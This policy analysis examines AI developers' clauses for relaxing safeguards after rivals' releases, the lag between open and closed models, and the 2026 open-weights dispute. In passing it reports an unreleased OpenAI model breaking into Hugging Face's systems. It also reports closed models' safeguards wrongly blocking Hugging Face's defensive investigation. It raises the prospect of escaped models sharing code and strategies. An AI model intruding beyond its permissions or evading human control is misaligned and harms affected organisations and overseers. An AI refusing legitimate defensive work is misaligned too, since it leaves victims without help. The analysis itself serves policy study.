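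In the meantime, the developer of C still needs its own rule. It could hold C back until the total falls, or release C only if the developer also reduces harm by more than 0.1 units, for example by helping to repair the software flaws that C can find. With the second option, it would have to show that the reduction was real and would not have happened otherwise, which may be as hard as showing that C adds only 0.1.

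## Rules that let a developer relax safeguards after a rival's release

The developer of C needed a rule for a world that other companies had already made more dangerous, and some of the largest AI companies have written one. They specify in advance which dangerous capabilities call for strong safeguards, but they may use weaker safeguards if another developer has a comparable model with less protection. A rival's release can therefore change which safeguards a developer must use, but not whether its model counts as dangerous.

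Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tied the comparison mainly to safeguards. Under Meta's 2025 test, and perhaps Microsoft's and Amazon's, other companies' models could affect whether a new model counted as dangerous at all.

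### Why companies want this option

Suppose two companies have equally capable closed models, and harm is 10 units a year while both have strong safeguards. If one company drops its safeguards, people who want to misuse a model use that company's, and harm rises to 20. If the other company then does the same, harm rises only to 21. The second company's safeguards therefore prevent 10 units of harm a year while its rival keeps its own, but only 1 after the rival drops them.

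OpenAI says that a rival's release could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Anthropic similarly said in its May 2025 policy that the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic in such a case would be "small". Google DeepMind puts more weight on collective action. It argues that some of its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

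None of the frameworks mentions competition as a reason, but Williams and colleagues suspect that it matters, because safeguards take money and time. For example, OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new system for monitoring models during training and testing uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. A rival without such a system could use that computing power for something else. But a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and a company that is already careful will find new regulations easier to meet.

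### The conditions in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

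Some of these thresholds include dates. For example, a model reaches the High level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons compared with the tools available in 2021, which is effectively a pre-AI baseline.

Under the marginal risk section of its framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires when another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, but only if several conditions are met.

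OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a rumour or an impressive test score should not be enough, although OpenAI does not describe what would be. The clause also applies when a rival has developed a system but not released it. That is odd if the worry is misuse, because outsiders can't misuse a model they have no access to. OpenAI can adjust its safeguards only within the same area, so a rival's poor protection against cyberattacks would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons.

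OpenAI must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It makes this judgement itself and does not define "meaningfully". The baseline already includes the risk added by the rival, so in the example above OpenAI would compare 21 with 20, and the earlier rise from 10 to 20 would not count against it.

Next, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Outsiders could then dispute the reasons, but the clause sets no notice period, so they might learn of it only after the weaker safeguards were in place.

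Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information that supports this claim. OpenAI says this is to avoid a race to the bottom, but it does not say how much more protective its safeguards have to be.

When the framework came out, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could allow this, but High and Critical describe a model's capabilities, and the remaining risk also depends on its safeguards. The clause lets OpenAI lower those safeguards to some extent, but not remove them simply because a rival has a similar model.

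A less noticeable passage may matter as much. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, advises on whether a deployment's safeguards are good enough. It must consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", using whatever public evidence exists about other companies' safeguards. This is part of the ordinary procedure, and the conditions on rigorous confirmation, public acknowledgement and stronger protection do not apply. OpenAI does not say whether a higher baseline should make the group more lenient or more cautious. If it makes the group more lenient, a rival's release could influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

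### Whether OpenAI's clause is still in force

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (Microsoft's framework has the same name), which explains how OpenAI meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In the newer document, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and it does not mention rivals' safeguards when explaining how it decides what is acceptable.

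In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, and OpenAI had found that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment and to suit more capable models, but it gave no date and did not mention the clause about rivals.

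OpenAI kept using the old framework in the meantime. In September, its *Path to Astra* declared Astra the company's first model at the Critical level and said the model needed stronger safeguards. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for its new training practices. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026, so the April 2025 clause seems to remain in force.

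Williams and colleagues give no example of a company using one of these clauses. OpenAI responded to Astra by increasing protection. It has promised to announce any use of its clause, so its silence is some evidence that it hasn't used it. Silence from a company that has made no such promise doesn't provide that evidence.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote theirs

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, had a much narrower exception. It allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. AI also had to be useful in stopping that actor, and Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. The reason for the exception was that the world might need Anthropic's model to defend itself.

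In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its emergency exception with a broader one, which it kept in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025. The new exception let Anthropic relax its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic also had to believe that its own contribution to the risk would be small, but there no longer had to be an emergency, and its model no longer had to help against the danger. If it used the exception, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government to reduce that risk. It also promised, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, to keep "more conservative safeguards" than the other developer.

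Because version 2.2 covered a rival that was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, Anthropic could have acted on a forecast. If the rival then delayed its model or added safeguards, Anthropic would have relaxed its own unnecessarily. OpenAI's clause is stricter here because it requires rigorous confirmation. But it includes no promise to seek regulation, as Anthropic's did. That promise addresses the total risk, which both companies say they can do little about alone. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 in February 2026.

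Google's first framework, in May 2024, had no such exception. Version 2, in February 2025, said that Google's adoption of its protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. Google removed that sentence in version 3, in September 2025, but kept a narrower exception for measures that protect the model from theft.

The wording of the security exception also changed. In version 2, Google could lower a model's security level if the model was no more capable than widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". This was weak evidence that the other models were harmless, but version 3 drops it and requires only that they be publicly available with weaker security, and so easier to obtain. Google may also lower security if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

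| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Google DeepMind, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival must have done | Developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Passed a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Made a similarly capable model publicly available with weaker security |
| What the company may lower | Safeguards in the same capability area | Required safeguards | Recommended security level |
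| Must it stay ahead of the rival? | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| What it promises to tell others | That it has made the adjustment, with supporting information | The overall level of risk, and the case for regulation | Not stated |

### The European Union's code

The EU's code of practice separates measures against harmful use or behaviour, which it calls safety mitigations, from measures against theft. Its Commitment 6, on security, exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Commitment 5, on safety, has no equally clear exemption.

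The code also lets companies do less testing on models that count as "similarly safe or safer". The new model must be no more dangerous than a reference model that has already been through a risk assessment, and the company must have no good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The company must also know a good deal about the reference model, which is easy if it built the model and difficult if a rival did. A company can therefore use this category to avoid repeating work on a model much like a safe one. Unlike the companies' clauses, the category doesn't let a company do less because a rival has released a dangerous model.

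### What a company must know about its rival

To use one of these clauses well, a company has to get three judgements right. Williams and colleagues set them out as steps:

1. The company determines whether the rival's model has passed a threshold for dangerous capability.
2. It determines whether the rival lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. It determines whether lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same.

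Companies find it hard to tell whether even their own models have passed a threshold that requires stricter protections. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with such protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold. It would know much less about a competitor's model. Published scores may come from different tests, and a company advertising its model may exaggerate.

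The second judgement may be harder still, because some safeguards are invisible from outside. A company may not disclose how it monitors users, either for commercial reasons or to keep them from evading the monitoring. Two companies can also use different methods to train their models to refuse dangerous requests and get equally good results. Companies have no well-established way to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to be able to compare them fairly with another company's.

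OpenAI treats test results for its own model as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. When a company is deciding whether to relax safeguards after a rival's release, the dangerous mistake is to overestimate the rival model's capabilities or underestimate its protections. A careful company would therefore have to assume that its own model may be riskier than tests suggest and that its rival's may be less risky than it appears. Companies under commercial pressure are likely to make the opposite assumptions.

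If a company had a 90% chance of being right at each of the three steps, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about 73% of the time. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models before, but a rival with poor safeguards may be the least willing to take part.

### When misuse would stay the same

Even with perfect information about the rival, the third judgement depends on how people misuse models. Williams and colleagues give three conditions for the risk of misuse to stay level when the models are equally capable: misusers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

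Awareness of the rival's model and the effort of switching to it matter most when the company considering weaker safeguards is the better known. Suppose that 100 people want help with an attack, and 30 of them know that the rival's model would give it. The other 70 try only the famous model, which refuses. If the famous company weakens its safeguards to match its rival's, all 100 can get help, even though the most dangerous model in the world is no more dangerous than before. Publicly acknowledging the change makes OpenAI accountable, but it might also tell people about the rival.

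The condition about using both models is easy to overlook because equal average capability can hide different strengths. Suppose an attack has two stages. The rival's model gets an attacker through the first stage 90% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and the developer's own model has the reverse rates. An attacker with either model alone succeeds 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2). An attacker with both can use the stronger model for each stage and succeed 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). A developer that compared only overall capability would wrongly conclude that its safeguards no longer mattered, when they were preventing most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

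The companies' argument applies best when the rival's model is well known, easy to use, and at least as good as the developer's own at every stage of the task. An open-weight model with those qualities would be the clearest case, since nobody can withdraw it after release.

### Accidents and loss of control

The argument about misuse depends on the assumption that a person who wants to do harm will look for the least protected model. That assumption doesn't apply to accidents, because someone who gets dangerous health advice from a chatbot, or whose mental health gets worse through using it, was not looking for a model with weak safeguards.

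The number of accidents depends on how many people use the less protected models. Suppose a company with 100 million users lowers its safeguards, and serious accidents rise from 1 to 3 per million users each year. That is 200 more accidents a year. A smaller rival may already have had the higher rate, but these accidents would be in addition to the rival's. The total would stay the same only if the company's users would otherwise have had those 200 accidents elsewhere.

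Most accidents of this kind fall outside OpenAI's clause, which covers only its three areas of severe harm. But those areas include models that cause severe harm by acting against their developer's wishes, and here too a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to relax safeguards. In the earlier example, a second model with a 1% chance of escaping human control roughly doubled the risk, and ten such models, if independent, would bring it to about 9.6%. Williams and colleagues think the danger could be greater still, because several escaped models might exchange code and strategies or make each other's behaviour more harmful.

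A clause that lets a developer relax safeguards after a rival's release would be easier to defend if it applied only to safeguards against misuse, but OpenAI's clause makes no such distinction. The Hugging Face breach shows why the distinction matters. The OpenAI model that broke in was unreleased, so nobody could have gone to a competitor for the same service. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. Monitoring would have been just as useful even if no other developer had monitored its own models.

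### How two firms can lead each other down

Williams and colleagues also worry that these clauses let the least responsible company set the standard for everyone. A small game shows that this can happen between two companies that each intend only to follow, even if neither behaves badly first.

Suppose two firms have equally capable models and score their safeguards from 0 to 10. Both start at 8. Each firm's rule lets it match a rival whose safeguards are weaker, and because weaker safeguards cost less, each firm lowers its own whenever the rule allows. Once a month, each firm estimates the other's score and, if the estimate is below its own score, lowers its safeguards to that level.

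If the estimates are accurate, both firms see an 8 and stay where they are. But suppose each underestimates the other by one point, perhaps because it can't see all of the other's safeguards. Each sees a 7 and moves to 7. The next month each sees a 6 and moves to 6. After eight months both are at 0, and each believed the other had gone first. The same fall happens if only one firm makes the mistake, but it takes twice as long.

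OpenAI's condition can prevent this decline. If each firm must stay at least one point above its estimate of the other, a firm at 8 that estimates its rival at 7 has to remain at 8. This works only while the required margin is at least as large as the error in the estimates.

| Rule | Estimates accurate | One point too low | Two points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the weaker rival | Both stay at 8 | Both fall by 1 a month | Both fall by 2 a month |
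| Stay one point above the rival | Both stay at 8 | Both stay at 8 | Both fall by 1 a month |

OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards "more protective" than a rival's would be stronger if it specified a margin based on the uncertainty in the comparison. Its requirement to share information should also help, since a rival could point out that OpenAI had misjudged the rival's safeguards.

The condition also makes it easier to recover. Under plain matching, both firms could end up with safeguards at 2 and 21 units of harm, as in the earlier example. A firm that restored its safeguards alone would reduce the harm only to 20. Each could cite the other's weak safeguards as a reason to stay at 2, even though they could return to 10 by acting together. A firm with OpenAI's condition must keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, so it would have to strengthen them if the rival did, but recovery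 still depends on the rival moving first.

The condition doesn't set a minimum. If one firm drops straight to 2, the other may go down to 3, which is still above its rival but five points below the level it once thought necessary. OpenAI would also have to judge that this added no meaningful risk, which may be the more useful condition here. It also doesn't matter how many companies keep their safeguards. If nine developers stay at 8 and one drops to 2, the clause lets OpenAI compare itself with the one that dropped.

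A promise to match a rival's cuts could in theory keep safeguards high. A firm that knows its rival will follow within weeks has less to gain from cutting its own safeguards, because its cost advantage will soon disappear. But this deters only a firm that would be worse off once both had weak safeguards, for instance because customers or governments would lose patience with the whole industry. A firm that would prefer that everyone spend less on safety still has reason to go first. OpenAI's condition also weakens the deterrent, because a company that keeps its safeguards slightly stronger than its rival's leaves the rival with part of its advantage.

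A common minimum would address this more directly. If both firms had to stay at 6 or above, a mistaken estimate could make them drop by two points at most, and a firm that dropped to 2 would be breaking a rule instead of setting a new standard. OpenAI has asked for something similar. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* covers a post in which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for common standards so that developers who put safety first do not lose out to competitors.

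## The case for judging a release by the time it leaves for defence

Even if every developer kept to a common minimum, dangerous capabilities would probably still spread, because training a model to any given level of ability gets cheaper over time. Some researchers therefore judge a release mainly by when it happens and how well prepared people will be. On this view, a developer might be right to withhold B today and to publish it a year later, once companies have repaired the software flaws it could exploit.

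### Why a dangerous capability becomes harder to contain

The cost of matching an earlier model can fall quickly. According to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth as much. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level would have to oversee more developers, and smaller ones, each year, and eventually perhaps private individuals.

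In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes rules for the most advanced models from rules for a fixed level of capability. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so a government can keep track of them. But a novice who wants to attack a power grid only needs a model that is good enough, and the cost of such a model keeps falling. Toner says a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

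She asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear weapons still depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, yet preventing their spread has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

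Toner was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. She thinks each measure may be useful, and she supports short delays before powerful models become public. But she objects to a plan that works only if the capability never spreads.

### What people can do before a capability spreads

Toner calls the time available for preparation an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee what a model will let criminals do, and it ends when such models are widely available. Developers can therefore lengthen it by publishing later, and testers can lengthen it by giving warning sooner, for instance by running trials of how much a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work.

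Bernardi and colleagues describe what people might do in that time. They trace harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has further effects. Most AI policy targets the first two steps. What they call adaptation targets the last three, taking the capability's spread as given.

One of their examples is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal documents and sell them to a foreign government.

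- The company can make the attack harder to attempt, by keeping the names and contact details of its staff off the internet. Bernardi and colleagues call this avoidance.
- It can make the attack less likely to succeed, by training staff to recognise such emails and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. This is defence.
- It can reduce the damage from a successful theft, by keeping some false documents among the real ones so that the buyer doesn't know what to trust. This is remedy.

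None of these measures requires control over the model. They also work against A and whatever models follow B, so adaptation is especially useful when earlier releases have already made total risk too high.

But adaptation can be very slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. Toner also warns that if AI advances fast enough, several new threats could arrive within a few years, and she is pessimistic about how society would cope. A new technique could even turn models that are already public into much better hackers, which would leave defenders no time to prepare. Toner also limits her argument to misuse. People have long experience with criminals getting better tools, but none with machines that are more capable than humans and act on their own.

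### What a delay is worth

Suppose B, once public, causes 10 units of harm a month until defences are ready and 2 a month afterwards. The table shows the harm over the next 12 months if the developer releases B now and if it waits until month 4.

| Situation | Release now | Release at month 4 | Harm avoided by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences will be ready at month 6 whatever the developer does | 6 × 10 + 6 × 2 = 72 | 2 × 10 + 6 × 2 = 32 | 40 |
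| Defenders need six months from the release itself | 6 × 10 + 6 × 2 = 72 | 6 × 10 + 2 × 2 = 64 | 8 |
| An equivalent model is already public, and B adds nothing to it | 72 | 72 | 0 |

The same four-month delay can avoid 40 units of harm, 8 or none. It avoids 8 if defenders only start work when B comes out. The six bad months still happen, but later in the year, and four months of harm at the lower rate fall outside the 12 months counted.

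If defences will be ready at month 6, each month of waiting avoids 10 units of harm before then and only 2 afterwards. If B would also bring benefits worth 5 units a month, the developer should wait until month 6 to release it. This argument therefore supports a temporary delay, and a developer who relies on it should be able to say which defences it is waiting for and roughly when they will be ready.

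A rival can shorten the useful part of the delay. If it will publish an equivalent model at month 2 anyway, waiting until month 4 avoids 20 units instead of 40.

If defenders need six months with B itself, the developer could give them private access now and publish at month 6. Harm over the year would then be only 12 units.

### Letting defenders go first

Some developers have tried roughly this with their closed models. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* recounts that Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its Mythos model was adept at finding software vulnerabilities, and strictly limited its release. OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra, the model it had placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group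 of testers. (Staged release is an older idea, which OpenAI had used for GPT-2 in 2019.)

But only those with access get the head start. According to CEPA, a think tank, the US government at first barred allied countries from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, then reversed the decision. A bank or hospital in an excluded country would have had to rely on others to fix the software it uses, and would have been protected only after installing those fixes.

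Restrictions can also hinder defenders who have no special access. Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The models' safeguards mistook the investigation for an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer that limits a model's cyber functions therefore needs a quick way to approve people with a legitimate use for them, including victims of an attack in progress.

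### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Private access helps only if defenders can finish before somebody publishes an equivalent model. Several groups have tried to measure how long an equivalent usually takes to appear.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into a single index of general capability. For each day from January to late May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. They recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test scores, and the open model only had to come out ahead in 5% of the recalculations to meet this generous standard. The average lag was four months on this standard, and six months when the open model had to have the higher score outright.

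*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only cyber capabilities. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. It also ran them on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. The open models were GLM-5.2, from Z.AI, and V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

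The US government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared V4-Pro with the leading American models across a wider range of abilities. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the result.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to October 2025 | Best open models, general capability | 3 months |
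| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open models, general capability | 4 months (6 on the stricter standard) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, general capability | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |

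On the simulated attack, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that had not been at the cyber frontier, so its lag there was presumably longer than seven months. UK AISI had found a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to be catching up in this area, although in Epoch's figures the gap widened slightly.

All these numbers are rough. Epoch warns that its estimate of the lag may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because closed developers don't always release their best models. UK AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate the open models, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them. Its simulated network also has nobody defending it. The lag can also vary by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs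 of half-assembled furniture.

UK AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jump in cyber ability it saw in April 2026, when it tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models had followed at the usual interval, an equivalent would have appeared between August and November.

The first major open model after that estimate was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with GLM-5.2 and the best American models.

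| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score for developing attacks on 41 known browser flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Attacks giving full control over what the program runs, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the best closed models, but averages can hide an important change. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. An attacker who can download a model can run it as often as they can afford to, so one success in ten may be enough. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert K3's results into a lag in months, and they describe the assessment as preliminary.

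These measurements help defenders only if somebody publishes them. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, US officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop issuing public assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. The K3 assessment came out the following month anyway. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested an earlier DeepSeek model within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months. If the lag is four to eight months, such a delay could use up most of it.

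### Whether holding back changes what becomes public

People who oppose restraint often say that someone else will publish an equivalent model anyway. A US appeals court considered a similar claim about coal in *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The Bureau had approved coal leases on public land in Wyoming, reasoning that if it refused, other mines would supply the same amount of coal and carbon emissions would be about the same. The court rejected this assumption because it lacked good evidence and contradicted basic economics. Less coal from Wyoming would tend to raise the price, and power companies would then burn less.

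A developer who relies on substitution should also have to produce evidence, but the economics of AI models favour restraint less than those of coal. Every tonne of replacement coal costs money to mine, whereas a single published model can supply everyone who wants it. If a rival publishes a model as good as B, it can replace B almost completely, so the effect of withholding B depends on whether a rival will publish one and how soon.

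Chinese companies currently publish most of the strongest open models, but they may not continue. In a speech the day after K3's release in July 2026, President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI but also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* mentions that China is weighing restrictions on its own top models. Alibaba already offers some of its stronger models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through its own service.

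The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that publishing weights is a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and that efforts to make money from it have begun. If so, American restraint alone would not stop these releases. But a company that wants to charge for its best model has a reason to stop giving it away.

Restraint can also slow rivals down, because some of them train their models on the outputs of competing models. This is called distillation, and it requires only access to the competing model's service. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused groups mainly based in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale (AP, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee also attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic and the US government both have reasons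 to emphasise copying over Chinese skill, and none of these accusations includes a measurement of how many months distillation saves.

The date on which a closed model becomes generally available matters a great deal if access to it saves a rival several months in building an open equivalent. For example, a rival might need ten months on its own but could finish within five months of getting access.

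| When the closed model becomes generally available | When the open equivalent appears |
|---|---|
| Now | Month 5 |
| Month 4 | Month 9 |
| Month 8 | Month 10 |

Restricting access for four months gives defenders four extra months, but restricting it for eight gives them only five, because after five months the rival no longer needs access. So besides giving some defenders a head start, limits like those on Mythos may also postpone the date by which everyone else needs to be ready.

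An open release can speed up the next one more directly. Other developers can train the published model further or learn from its outputs, and no one can cut off their access. An open release can also create political pressure to release other models openly. K3's success prompted American companies to campaign for open weights, and the House committee's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative".

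### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The companies' campaign began on 24 July 2026 with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Nvidia and Meta were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models of comparable ability when attackers use advanced AI, and that more people can find and repair flaws when models are open. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

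Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement the company published. He denied wanting a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

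He also doubted that wide access would necessarily help defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if all went well.

Both sides have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips, rent out servers or build products on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But their main disagreement about safety is partly about whether defenders have enough time, which may differ between fields. Hugging Face's investigation partly supports the letter's claim about cybersecurity. It shows that existing open models were useful to a defender, but not that a stronger one would help defenders more than attackers. Software companies can sometimes repair a flaw within days. If Amodei is right about biology, a lag of four to eight months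 is far too short there. Defenders would have to start long before any model reached the dangerous level, or developers would have to hold such models back for much longer than they hold back anything now.

The Trump administration was meanwhile deciding which models to examine before release. On 4 August, officials told leading American companies that its new testing framework would not cover open-weight models, including those from China. The government has not published the framework, so the details come from people who attended or heard about the meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Participation is voluntary. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were still considering whether to include open models.

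There was a practical reason to leave out the Chinese models. A voluntary scheme depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, and in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one person familiar with the discussions said that "China doesn't care about that". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI, objected more broadly that compulsory testing would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same constraints (Fortune, 2026). Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global to be effective, but he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, since it has as much to fear from them as anyone.

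The difficulty of reaching Chinese developers doesn't explain why the framework also leaves out American open models, whose developers could take part. The government currently reviews models before release if a company could withdraw them later, but it doesn't review open models, which nobody can withdraw.

Outside evaluators can test an open model without the developer's help once it is available, but this may leave defenders little time to prepare. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July, which gave defenders four days' notice of what the model could do before the weights were due.

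## Whether a cheaper, stronger or more easily modified model adds risk

Those four days were useful to defenders only if K3 would let attackers do things they couldn't already do with GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. K3 was clearly better at hacking, but even a model with the same test scores as an earlier one can add to the harm people do. It may run on cheaper hardware and so reach more people, or its safeguards may be easier to remove.

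### When the second model is cheaper to run

Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model to commit the same crime. Only 20 of them can run model A, but 300 can run model B, which needs much less hardware and gets the same test scores. If 1% of the people with a working model succeed, A leads to 0.2 successful crimes on average and B to 3. Testers who compared only the scores would conclude that B adds no risk.

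Small models are usually weaker than large ones, so equal scores may be unrealistic. But even if B's users succeeded only a tenth as often, they would still commit 0.3 crimes on average, more than A's users.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between releasing a model and making it accessible. They divide access into resourcing, technical usability and utility. Resourcing means the hardware and money needed to run the model. Technical usability is how easily people can operate it, which depends partly on whether it has a simple app. Utility is what they can get out of it, apart from its performance on tests. For example, Llama 3.1 supported eight languages and DeepSeek v3 more than 60, so a criminal who writes in Vietnamese might get much more from DeepSeek v3 even if the two models did equally well in English.

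The cost of running a private copy varies widely. The table lists the price of the graphics processors alone, as reported by Solaiman and colleagues for early 2025, and the price of renting the same model from a company that hosts it. Hosts charge by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word.

| Model | Hardware for a private copy | Cost of processors | Hosted price per million tokens of output |
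|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | At least 8 Nvidia H100s | $200,000 | $16 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 8 Nvidia H200s | $256,000 | $1.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | About 7 Nvidia H200s (estimate) | $224,000 | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 8B version | A personal computer | None beyond the computer | Not stated |

The hardware estimate for GLM-5.2 is based on its size, which the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) gives as 753 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 753 gigabytes. Solaiman and colleagues add about 20% for working memory, which brings the total to roughly 900 gigabytes, more than six times the 141 gigabytes that one H200 GPU holds. By the same calculation, an 8-billion-parameter model needs only about 10 gigabytes, though it is much less capable.

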